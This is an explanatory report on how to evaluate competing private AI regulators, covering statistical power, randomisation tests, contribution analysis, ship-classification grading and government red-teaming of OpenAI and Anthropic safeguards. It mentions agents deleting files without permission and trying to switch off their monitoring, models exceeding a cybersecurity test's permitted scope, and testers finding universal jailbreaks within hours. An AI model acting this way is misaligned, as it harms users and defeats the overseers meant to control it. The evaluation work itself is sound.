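AI incidents are often not independent. A fault in one model release can cause the same failure in thousands of sessions until somebody fixes it. If every fault causes 10 incidents, then 350 incidents come from only 35 separate faults, and the evaluator needs about 3,500 incidents to detect a 20% cut. If a few faults cause most of the incidents, the evaluator needs even more.

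Developers also differ from one another in ways that more sessions do not average out. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that allows for this. With developers as the clusters, it becomes

developers per group = 1 + 7.84 × [(λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ y + k²(λ₀² + λ₁²)] ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)².

Here y is each developer's exposure, and k is the standard deviation of developers' true rates divided by their average. As y grows, the first term in the square brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. The last column of the table shows how many developers each group would need with unlimited sessions if k were 0.25.

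| Reduction to detect | Comparison incidents, if independent | Developers per group, if rates vary by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 90 |
| 20% | 353 | 22 |
| 30% | 148 | 10 |
| 50% | 47 | 4 |

A k of 0.25 is probably too low for raw incident rates, because safeguards vary so much between companies. But adjusting for each developer's earlier incident rate removes lasting differences between developers, so k then measures only the remaining variation. Rutterford and colleagues consider this kind of adjustment arguably the most effective way to reduce the problem.

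Medical researchers face the same limit. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials with a fixed number of clusters* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of support for breastfeeding mothers in an English region with 40 midwifery teams. The trial was meant to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If mothers under the same team were only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.005), 22 mothers per team would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise. At a correlation of 0.07, which similar trials had also found, no number of mothers per team would be enough. The smallest detectable rise would be 12 percentage points, and detecting a smaller one would require more teams.

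### Six developers and twenty possible draws

Suppose six developers agree to be assigned by lottery, three to Regulator A and three to Regulator B. A year later, A's clients have 28, 31 and 37 precursor events per billion sessions, and B's have 40, 44 and 51. The averages are 32 and 45, a gap of 13.

To judge whether luck could explain the gap, the evaluator assumes that each developer would have had the same rate under either regulator, then calculates the gap that every other possible draw would have produced. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six developers to A. The actual draw gave A the three lowest rates, and the opposite draw would have given them to B. Only these two draws produce a gap as large as 13, so the two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10.

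This method, called randomisation inference, needs no assumption about how incident rates are distributed, because the probabilities come from the lottery. But with six developers split three and three, the smallest p-value it can give is 0.10. The p-value would still be 0.10 if B's clients had 50,000 events per billion.

Eight developers can be split four and four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03. The next smallest is 4 ÷ 70, or about 0.057, so a result passes a 5% test only if all four of A's clients have lower rates than all four of B's. If rates otherwise vary by about 25% and every developer has plenty of sessions, a regulator that truly cuts incidents by 20% would produce such a result only about 12% of the time. One that halves them would do so about 77% of the time. An experiment with eight developers could therefore detect a very large difference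 between two regulators but would usually miss a moderate one.

Some sensible precautions raise the lowest p-value that a small trial can produce. If officials pair similar developers and draw lots within each pair, four pairs allow only 16 possible assignments, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.125. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, a paper on a trial in Uganda, gives the minimum sample as four units per group without pairing, or six pairs with it.

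A lottery among so few developers can also produce unbalanced groups. If two of the eight are much larger than the rest and both go to A, the evaluator may want to compare the result only with draws that also give A both. There are 15 such draws, so the smallest possible p-value rises to about 0.07. Officials could prevent this imbalance by guaranteeing each regulator one of the two large developers, which leaves 40 possible draws and a minimum p-value of exactly 0.05.

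For regulators to compete, each needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them, which is why Hadfield and Clark doubt that competition can survive with only two or three companies to regulate. They suggest that governments might cap each regulator's market share. But the more regulators share a fixed number of developers, the less an evaluator can learn about each regulator. If four regulators share eight developers equally, each has two clients, and a lottery between any two regulators has only six possible draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.33.

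### Tests for a handful of clients

Without a lottery, a standard statistical test comparing Regulator A's few clients with a large comparison group can be badly misleading. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025, revised May 2026), a survey, reports simulations in which the treatment had no effect and 100 units were untreated. A common test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five.

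The test fails because it estimates chance variation among the treated units from how much they differ from one another. With only one treated unit, there are no differences to measure, so the calculated uncertainty is close to zero. A larger comparison group does not solve the problem, because the test's reliability depends on the number of treated units, not their share of the total.

The survey covers several replacements, each of which uses an assumption to make up for the missing information. An evaluator can estimate the role of luck from the comparison developers, as the study of California's tobacco programme did with other states. This assumes that A's client is no more erratic than the comparison developers, which is doubtful if the client is much smaller. The method also needs at least 20 comparison developers to reach 5% significance with one client.

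Another approach compares the client's latest result with its own earlier fluctuations. It can work with few comparison developers, but it requires a long record and assumes that the size of the fluctuations would have stayed the same. A new generation of models could easily make that assumption false.

The evaluator can estimate A's effect on each client separately, then flip the signs of those estimates in every possible combination and average each set. If A has no effect, and chance is as likely to raise a client's rate as to lower it by the same amount, the average of the original estimates should not stand out among the others. The test needs at least six clients, because with fewer it cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

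Alvarez and colleagues advise choosing between methods by how believable their assumptions are in the case at hand. An evaluator who finds several methods believable can report all their p-values and rely on the largest. This is cautious as long as at least one method is valid, though it may miss real effects.

### Counting precursor events

The cheapest way to get more data is to count precursor events instead of serious incidents. Their relation to serious harm is

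serious incidents = precursor events × share that become serious.

A 20% fall in precursor events means a 20% fall in serious incidents only if the regulator doesn't change the share of precursor events that become serious. If A's clients fix the easy faults and the remaining events are 25% more likely to become serious, the number of serious incidents stays the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Even if no one makes a mistake, precursor events can fall sharply while the expected number of serious incidents barely changes. Suppose that in one year clients log 950 attempts by agents to delete files and 50 attempts by agents to switch off their monitoring. One in 100,000 deletion attempts leads to serious harm, compared with one in 100 attempts to switch off monitoring. If Regulator A halves the deletion attempts and changes nothing else, precursor events fall by almost half, but expected serious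 incidents fall by less than 1%.

A count of precursor events can also miss a regulator's effect. A regulator that makes clients install a better emergency stop may prevent serious harm without reducing the number of times an agent misbehaves.

An evaluator could count each type of event separately and give more weight to those closer to harm. But the evaluator has too few serious incidents to estimate the weights. Events one step short of disaster are the most informative and also the rarest. A reasonable compromise is to publish results for several types, and to treat a fall as evidence that serious harm has declined only if it includes the types that experts consider most dangerous. The evaluator should name those types before seeing the data, since a regulator could otherwise point to whichever type had improved.

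### Smaller units and longer periods

Eight developers with five products each provide 40 products to study. Dividing developers into products creates no new incidents, however, and products that share a model tend to fail together. Rutterford and colleagues give the standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Here n is the number of products per developer and ρ is the correlation between products of the same developer. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 40 products provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as eight, one per developer. Successive releases of a model are also correlated, since each inherits much of its training and many of its safeguards from the last. There are far more deployers than developers, and they are less alike, but studying them shows only how a regulator affects the use of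 AI, not how it affects the model itself.

Waiting longer does produce new incidents. If the comparison group has 10 serious incidents a year, the evaluator can collect 47 in just under five years and 350 in 35. But by the time the evidence was strong enough, the result would be an average over several generations of technology, covering products that developers no longer sold. A regulator might oversee chatbots well in the first year and autonomous agents poorly in the fifth.

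Officials could use the time better by repeating the lottery. If the six developers draw again after a year, the two draws together have 20 × 20 = 400 possible outcomes, and the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.10 to 0.005. As with any rotation, though, lasting repairs hide part of the difference between regulators.

### Pooling and shrinkage

An evaluator can also pool the clients of all licensed regulators. If there are ten regulators, and the estimates of their effects have independent errors and a standard error of 8 percentage points each, the average of the estimates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. An average reduction of 10% would then be easy to distinguish from zero. But the average measures the effect of regulators in general, and a licensing authority has to decide about particular ones.

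Shrinkage combines the two kinds of information. It pulls each regulator's estimate towards the group average, and pulls noisy estimates further:

shrunken estimate = group average + w × (estimate − group average)

w = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the regulators' true effects, and s is the standard error of the estimate. In this example, the group average is a 10% reduction and σ is 5 points.

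| | Estimated reduction | Standard error (s) | Weight (w) | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 30% | 15 points | 0.1 | 12% |
| Regulator B | 18% | 5 points | 0.5 | 14% |

A has the more impressive raw figure, but it is so noisy that B is the better bet.

Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, explain that shrinkage adds some bias to reduce noise. It improves a set of decisions overall, such as which of many schools to reform, but understates the effect of a true outlier. If A really cuts incidents by 30%, the shrunken estimate misses most of that reduction until A has more clients. Someone who wants to know only about A, not how it compares with others, can use the unshrunken estimate with its margin of error.

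The formula also requires a good estimate of σ. Hull and Kolesár illustrate the formula with North Carolina schools, treating each grade at each school as a unit, which gives them 172 units for elementary schools alone. With five regulators, the estimate of σ would be little better than a guess. The simple version of the formula also assumes that a regulator's effect is unrelated to how precisely that effect is estimated. This assumption would be wrong if good regulators attracted more clients and so had smaller standard errors.

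### Why ranks stay uncertain

In the example of ten regulators, the average effect had a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference between any two regulators had a standard error of about 11 points, because it contains the noise of both estimates and no averaging reduces it. A ranking depends entirely on such differences. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* makes the same point about hospitals: it is easier to distinguish a hospital from the national average than from another hospital.

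*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) used far more data than an evaluator of AI regulators could expect to have. The researchers sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications to large US companies, up to 1,000 to each. Applicants with distinctively Black names received 7% fewer replies than those with distinctively white names, a clear average effect. But when the researchers graded 97 of the companies and required about 80% confidence to rank one above another, the data supported only three grades. These grades had an estimated correlation of 0.21 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adding information about each company's industry produced a fourth grade and raised the correlation to 0.32.

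The grades were still useful. In the three-grade version, companies with the worst grade had an average gap of 24% between white and Black applicants, compared with 3% for those with the best. A licensing authority might likewise be able to identify a few very good or very bad regulators, even if it could not rank the rest.

Official league tables rarely show this uncertainty. The software guide *csranks* (2024) reports that the United Kingdom's true rank in an international mathematics test could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. In *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, 70% of US hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking between two reporting periods, even though the periods overlapped. Real changes in performance are unlikely to explain so much movement, according to the study. A licensing authority that acted on such a table would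 sometimes punish a regulator for bad luck.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

None of these methods can estimate a regulator's effect on a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred. The count is zero for both A's clients and the comparison group, and it would be zero whether A had prevented a disaster or done nothing.

A period without catastrophes sets an upper limit on their rate. If independent catastrophes happened at a constant rate of 3 ÷ T a year, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in T years. Five years without one therefore rule out little more than rates above 0.6 a year. A regulator that cut the rate from one per century to one per millennium would do enormous good, but at either rate, five years would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe.

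Waiting longer would not help, because at one catastrophe per century, a comparison group would need about 4,700 years to accumulate the 47 events required to detect a halving of the rate. A single catastrophe would prove that the risk was real, but if it struck one of B's clients, it would provide almost no evidence about whether A was the better regulator. A large enough catastrophe would also harm A's clients and everyone else, leaving no unaffected group to study.

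In Hadfield and Clark's own example of regulating the most advanced models, a government expert group would license private testing companies to reduce the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. The group would judge a company by whether its tests justify high confidence that a model can withstand the best available attacks, not by counting disasters. An evaluator could estimate how much a testing company improves its clients' resistance to those attacks, perhaps even with a lottery. But that improvement, like the hours that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed for a jailbreak, would not show how many attacks were prevented.

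## Tracing incidents and fixes to the regulator case by case

An evaluator with too few developers or incidents for a comparison can still trace what Regulator A found in each case, what the client changed as a result, and what harm the change prevented. Dated reports and records of code changes can document the finding and the change. The harm prevented is harder to establish because it did not happen.

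### Mayne's six steps

Evaluators of public programmes use a method of this kind called contribution analysis. Mayne, who created the method, recommends it in *Contribution analysis* (2008) for cases where an experiment is not practical. It relies on a theory of change, an account of the steps by which a programme is supposed to produce its result.

Suppose Regulator A claims credit for a client's fall from 40 precursor events per billion sessions to 28. The evaluator would then take six steps:

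1. State the question: did A's work help to cause the fall, and could its part have been substantial?
2. Write down the theory of change and the rival explanations. In A's account, its testers found that agents were deleting files without permission, the client made the agents ask users to confirm, and deletions fell. But a new model might have caused the fall, the client might have planned the confirmation step already, or it might have changed its logging.
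3. Gather evidence on each link, such as A's report, the client's work orders and the event logs.
4. Write out the claim that the evidence supports, and note where a sceptic would attack it.
5. Collect more evidence on those weak points.
6. Revise the claim.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, a guide for practitioners, presents the steps as a loop, since new evidence often sends the evaluator back to the theory.

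Testing the rival explanations is the most important step, because almost any regulator can tell a plausible story about its own work. The evaluator looks for evidence that would differ between explanations. Suppose unauthorised deletions fell from 15 per billion sessions to 5, while all other events fell only from 25 to 23. A better model or less thorough logging would probably have lowered the count of other events by more. The dates on the client's work orders would show whether its engineers had scheduled the confirmation step before A's report arrived.

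When the links hold and the evaluator has accounted for the main rival explanations, it is reasonable to conclude that the programme was "a contributory cause", a phrase TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes from Befani and Mayne. This is a yes-or-no judgement, and critics object that the method cannot measure the size of the contribution, meaning how far the outcome differs from the counterfactual. A would be a contributory cause whether its work had prevented 1 of the 12 events or 11.

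If file deletions had fallen by 8%, as the other events did, 13.8 would have remained instead of 5, so a rough estimate is that the confirmation step prevented about 9. But this estimate comes from using the other events as a comparison group, not from the six steps.

The full method is also demanding. *Tools and Tips* (2021), a brief from Itad, a consultancy that uses contribution analysis to evaluate advocacy campaigns, says that Itad's staff have not managed to carry out all six steps in full. Nobody raised a hand when they asked a conference audience whether anyone else had.

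### Grading classification societies on detained ships

Shipping authorities already routinely trace failures to private overseers. Many countries let private classification societies survey the ships on their registers and issue the required safety certificates. Inspectors then check ships in the ports they visit. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates these inspections for 28 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, though it suspended Russia's in 2022. Inspectors can detain a ship with serious defects, and for each such defect they decide whether the society that certified the ship should have caught it.

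The rules are in Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)*. The society must have issued or endorsed the certificate that covers the defect, and nobody else may have surveyed the ship for that certificate since. The defect then counts against the society in these cases:

- Serious corrosion, cracking or buckling of the structure counts unless it clearly happened after the society's last survey.
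- A serious defect in equipment or fittings counts if the last survey was less than 90 days ago, or if the defect clearly existed at the time.
- Out-of-date equipment counts if it was already out of date at the last survey.
- Plans or manuals that lack a required approval count if the approval was clearly missing then too.
- A failure of the ship's safety management counts if it clearly existed at the society's last audit and that audit took place within the past 90 days.
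- A breach of the rules on seafarers' working conditions counts if it clearly existed at the last inspection.

Accidental damage does not count, and nor does missing equipment that someone has probably stolen.

The burden of proof depends on how quickly a defect can develop. Steel usually takes years to rust through, so the inspector blames the society unless there is clear evidence that the damage is new. A fire pump can break overnight, so once 90 days have passed, the inspector needs clear evidence that the fault is old before blaming the society.

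Paris MoU grades every society whose ships had at least 60 inspections over three years. It calculates two limits on the number of detentions:

limits = N × p ± (0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))).

N is the number of inspections, p is the allowed detention rate of 2%, and z is 1.645, for a confidence level of 95%. A society with more detentions than the upper limit gets a low grade, one with fewer than the lower limit gets a high grade, and the rest get a medium grade. For 640 inspections, the formula gives 12.8 ± 6.3, which the Paris MoU rounds to limits of 6 and 19.

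According to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors detained ships in 688 of 16,474 inspections in 2025, or 4.18%. Detentions that they blamed on a society were much rarer, at 0.43% of inspections. (An inspection counts more than once if several societies had certified the ship.) The grades now in force come from Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026), which has 11 entries graded high, 18 medium and 3 low. These are some of them:

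| Society | Inspections | Detentions blamed on it | Rate | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Intermaritime Certification Services | 78 | 0 | 0% | High |
| Dromon Bureau of Shipping | 640 | 7 | 1.1% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |

The grades mainly identify the worst societies. The allowed detention rate of 2% is nearly five times the average in the table, and Lloyd's Register could have had eight times as many detentions and kept its high grade. Intermaritime has a high grade because it had no detentions, but with only 78 inspections, its true rate could be as high as 3.8%.

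Inspectors in different ports may also treat similar defects differently where their training is uneven, according to Kühl's (2026) *Ensuring consistency in PSCO qualification schemes*, written for marine insurers. The societies' own association wanted international audits to examine inspectors' qualifications more consistently, but in July 2026 too few governments supported the idea. Tokyo MoU's *Performance of Recognized Organization* applies the same kind of grading in the Asia-Pacific. The Phoenix Register of Shipping was responsible for detentions in 3.3% of inspections there, compared with 1.1% under the Paris system. The gap could reflect different ships, different inspectors or chance.

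From 6 July 2027, each serious defect will count against whichever society issued or endorsed the relevant certificate, according to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*. Inspectors will no longer decide whether the society was to blame, which removes one source of inconsistency, but they must still judge whether a defect is serious enough to detain the ship. A society will get a high grade if its detention rate is below the overall average and a low grade if its rate is at least twice the average.

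The new list is meant only to help inspectors choose which ships to inspect, and for that they only need to know that a society's ships tend to be bad. A licensing authority that copied the new rule would face the selection problem again, because a society that took on old ships would look worse than one that turned them away.

### What detentions leave out

Under both systems, societies get no credit for the failures they prevent. When a surveyor makes an owner replace rusted plates, the port inspector finds sound steel and records nothing. A society that had ordered a thousand such repairs and missed ten defects would have a worse record than a society with new ships that had ordered none and missed nine. The records don't show whether a rival society would have caught a missed defect, and they cover only ships that inspectors board. Paris MoU says that some possibly substandard ships cross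 its members' coastal waters without calling at a port.

After a serious AI incident, a licensing authority could ask similar questions: whether the fault existed at the regulator's last assessment, whether it was within the scope of that assessment, and whether a competent tester would have found it. A 90-day window would be too long, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It would be better to tie responsibility to the version of the model and the safeguards that the regulator assessed. Developers would then have to keep old versions so that investigators could test them.

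Such investigations could expose a negligent regulator. To credit a good one, officials need records of flaws that it found before they caused harm.

### Flaws that outside testers reported

The best-documented cases come from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their testing resembles what a regulator might do, although neither is a private regulator and the developers worked with them voluntarily.

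In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so CAISI's report almost certainly prompted the fix.

What the fix prevented is much less certain. CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and had to combine them with another technique to build an attack that worked about half the time. Perhaps no criminal would have built such an attack before OpenAI found the flaws itself.

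UK AISI's work with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules and some to further training of its classifiers. The testers could see internal information that attackers cannot, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access helps testers find more in a limited time, but OpenAI notes that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find. Counting every report as a prevented attack would therefore exaggerate UK AISI's contribution.

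Fixes also differ in how much they cover. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses that the two bodies found in the classifiers that guard its models. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The report of that jailbreak may have been worth more than all the others, because the new design could also stop undiscovered attacks.

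Both accounts come from the companies. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also says the developers improved their security because of CAISI's work, but both NIST and UK AISI refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. An evaluator should therefore not treat the four statements as four independent pieces of evidence. A developer may be generous with credit to a government it wants to please, and might be just as generous to a regulator it had chosen and paid.

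In 2026 OpenAI had more outside testing done before it released GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and that OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to close the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

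Fixing one jailbreak prevents little if an attacker can find another within hours. In that case, the time testers need to find a new jailbreak after each round of fixes is a better measure of a regulator's contribution than the number of reports and fixes. If that time grows from three hours to thirty, the fixes are making attacks harder. A regulator could report a new jailbreak every day without making anyone much safer if the time stayed at three hours.

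Outside testing can cause incidents as well as prevent them. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test that UK AISI was running. An evaluator estimating how much harm a regulator's findings prevented should subtract any harm that the regulator's own tests caused.

### From a fix to the harm prevented

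For a flaw that is already causing trouble, an evaluator can estimate the benefit of fixing it early:

events prevented = events per month × months gained × share of events that the fix stops.

Suppose a flaw causes 4 precursor events a month, the client would have found it three months later without Regulator A, and the fix stops 90% of the events. Regulator A then prevented 4 × 3 × 0.9, or about 11 events. The client's logs show how many events occurred per month before the fix and how many continue after it. Nobody can observe the three-month difference, so the evaluator has to estimate it from how long the client usually takes to find similar flaws, or from signs that its engineers were already investigating.

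If nobody has exploited a flaw, the logs show zero events per month. This was probably true of the two flaws CAISI found, as OpenAI reported no attacks that used them. Any estimate of the benefit then depends on a guess about how soon an attacker would have found the flaw, and reasonable experts' guesses could differ by a factor of a hundred.

### What the developer would have found anyway

Comparing the flaws found by two sets of testers can narrow down part of what would have happened without the regulator. Suppose a client's own testers find 60 flaws in a new agent and Regulator A's testers find 30, including 20 that the client's testers also found.

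| | A found | A missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client found | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Client missed | 10 | about 20 | about 30 |
| Total | 30 | about 60 | about 90 |

A's annual report might mention 30 flaws, but if the client found 20 of them itself, A added only 10. The two lists can also be used to estimate how many flaws exist, by the same method as for two searches of one set of logs. A found 20 of the client's 60 flaws, or a third. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 30 imply a total of about 90, including about 20 that neither found. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 72 to 106.

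A's contribution to what testers found is between 10 and 30 flaws, as long as the client searched as hard as it would have without A and would not have found the 10 later. It is 10 if the client found all 20 shared flaws unaided, and rises towards 30 if hints from A led the client to some of them. Such hints are likely when the two teams talk every week, as UK AISI's and OpenAI's did.

As with the logs, the estimate of 90 also requires the two searches to be independent, and they are not when both teams look in the same places. Suppose there are really 40 easy flaws and 120 hard ones:

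| | Number | Client finds | A finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| Hard flaws | 120 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 160 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

The lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, so the evaluator would again estimate 90 flaws in all, including 20 that both teams missed. In fact there are 160, and both teams missed 90 of them. AI testers may often miss the same flaws, because they read the same research and use similar automated tools. The count of 10 flaws that A added is still correct, since it does not assume that the teams' findings are independent.

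Dividing the work between the teams causes the opposite error. Anthropic gave government testers documents about known vulnerabilities so that they would not search blindly. That is a sensible use of their time, but it reduces the overlap and so makes the estimated total too high. If the client fixes its 60 flaws before A arrives, there is no overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

To use the method, an evaluator would have both teams test the same version of the system before any fixes, and keep their lists of problems secret from each other until both had finished. OpenAI did not report how much the teams' findings overlapped for GPT-5.6. It improved the safeguards while outsiders were testing them, which was better for safety but makes it harder to work out who would have found which problems.

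### A developer that relies on its regulator

A developer may search less because it expects its regulator to find what it misses. Suppose regulator A's client would have found 75 flaws without A, but cut its own testing and found only 60. A's testers found 10 flaws that the client had missed, but the total is still only 70, so A's contribution is 70 − 75 = −5.

Oversight can also make a developer search harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If the client would have found only 50 flaws without A, but found 60 because it did not want A to embarrass it, A's contribution is 20. The records would list the 10 extra flaws as the client's own findings.

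OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks while giving outside testers more access than before. This is some evidence against the idea that developers do less testing themselves when outsiders also test, but a more capable model needs more testing anyway, and nobody knows how much OpenAI would have done without outside testers.

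An evaluator could use a small lottery to measure how a client changes its own testing in response to Regulator A's. Before a client with many products begins its tests, officials draw lots to decide which products A will also test, and tell the client the result. If the client's testers then find an average of 50 flaws per product in those A will test and 60 in the others, they are relying on A. The client might have moved testers from the first set to the second, so the evaluator should also check whether its total testing hours have changed.

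## Using the estimates to renew or revoke licences

If a licensing authority uses its estimates to renew or revoke licences, regulators have a reason to influence those estimates. Regulator A can improve its estimate by preventing incidents, but also by turning away risky developers, recruiting clients that have just had a bad year or encouraging clients to define incidents narrowly. An estimate that used to track a regulator's contribution well may stop doing so once licences depend on it.

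### Three scores and three winners

An authority could score a regulator on its clients' incident rate, on how much that rate has improved over time, or on the regulator's estimated contribution. In this example, rates are in precursor events per billion sessions. The expected rate is what the same clients would have had under a typical licensed regulator, because they would move to one if they lost their own.

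| | Rate before | Rate now | Expected rate | Improvement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 40 | 28 | 32 | 30% | 12.5% fewer events |
| Regulator B | 20 | 17 | 17 | 15% | None |
| Regulator C | 60 | 54 | 72 | 10% | 25% fewer events |

Regulator B has the best level, A has the best improvement, and C has the best contribution. C's clients were launching risky agents that would have raised their rate to 72, and C kept it at 54.

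C has both the worst level and the smallest improvement, so an authority that used either measure to decide which licence to revoke would choose C. C's clients would then move to a typical regulator and have a third more events. Revoking B's licence would not affect safety, because B's clients would do just as well elsewhere.

The level still matters for other decisions. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to show that they achieve an outcome set by government, and 54 events per billion may be more than the public should accept. If it is, the sensible response is to restrict the products of C's clients and let C keep its licence, because C is holding their rate down.

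Each score also gives regulators a different perverse incentive. A level score rewards them for signing up developers who are already careful. An improvement score rewards them for signing up developers when their safety is at its worst, and leaves little to gain from a client that is already safe. A contribution score is harder to manipulate, but if the authority calculates it by comparing regulators with one another, a regulator gains by keeping its best tests secret from other regulators' clients.

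### Job-training centres paid by results

Governments often base payments on outcome levels rather than estimated effects. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that levels are cheap to calculate and available within months, while estimates of effects take years, require expensive analysts and lead to disputes about method.

Their study is the best test of whether a level can be used as a measure of a contribution. The Job Training Partnership Act, a US programme that began in 1982, trained disadvantaged people through more than 600 local centres. States rewarded centres according to trainees' employment and wages when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. These rewards could add as much as 20% to 30% to a successful centre's regular budget. The federal government supplied a formula for adjusting the targets to local conditions and the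 mix of trainees, but the system included no estimate of what trainees would have earned without the programme.

An experiment at 16 centres randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could enter the programme and a group that could not for 18 months. Heckman and colleagues sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, schooling and training centre. They checked whether the subgroups with the best short-term results were also those that had gained most from the programme after 18 and 30 months.

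Heckman and colleagues concluded that the measures tied to payment had "essentially a zero correlation" with long-term effects. No short-term measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains. Of the 32 relationships they estimated for men and women, 20 were negative. Only one of the 32 was statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, and it was also negative.

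This is probably because people who would have found good jobs without training raise a centre's score but not its effect, and because training can lead people into further education, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. Similarly, if an AI regulator persuades a client to rebuild its monitoring, recorded incidents may rise for a year before the true number falls.

The experiment compared subgroups of trainees, but a licensing authority has to compare providers. In *Analysis of Associations between Contemporaneous Job Corps Performance Measures and Impact Estimates*, Fortson and Schochet (2011) compared 100 centres in Job Corps, a mostly residential US programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. They estimated each centre's effect using another national experiment, which randomly assigned nearly 81,000 young people. The correlation between a centre's overall rating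 and its effect on earnings was −0.14 for 1997 and −0.09 for 1998, neither significantly different from zero.

Students at highly rated centres had better results, but so did people in the control group whom counsellors had expected to send to those centres and who never went, so the ratings were crediting centres for the kind of students they enrolled. Adjusting the ratings for students' characteristics changed the rankings but did not make them better at identifying effective centres. For 1997 earnings, the correlation became slightly more negative, at about −0.2.

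The true correlations may be somewhat stronger than these figures, because the experiment had well under 200 people per centre, which made the estimated effects noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The ratings may also have improved services. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, points out that a rating system can do this without measuring what a programme causes. But an authority that closed the lowest-rated Job Corps centres would have had little reason to think they were the least effective.

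### Surgeons with published death rates

Rewards based on outcomes can also change whom a provider accepts. The evidence from job training is mixed. Heckman and colleagues cite a study of one Texas centre where staff favoured the most disadvantaged applicants, although this was likely to lower the centre's score. Heart surgeons seem to have been more careful to choose patients who would not lower their scores.

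In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. These figures included risk-adjusted rates. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used difference-in-differences to compare elderly patients in these two states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994.

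After publication, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than the trend elsewhere would predict, with hospital use in the previous year about 4% to 5% lower. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals cannot easily turn away, had not become healthier, so surgeons were evidently choosing easier cases. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published scores.

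The policy looked successful among patients who had bypass surgery, whose death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, but deaths did not fall among all heart attack patients, including those who never had the operation. Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

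Surgeons can avoid difficult cases because they know things about a patient that the risk-adjustment formula leaves out. Dranove and colleagues explain that even a formula that is right on average can discourage a cautious surgeon from treating very ill patients. Their results vary more, and a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals would improve it less. A private AI regulator with six clients would have even more reason to worry about luck. If it could lose its licence over one serious incident, it might refuse the developer of the most capable model, where good oversight matters most.

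The scores had some good effects. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. The study also covers only the first few years, before poor surgeons had much time to improve or leave.

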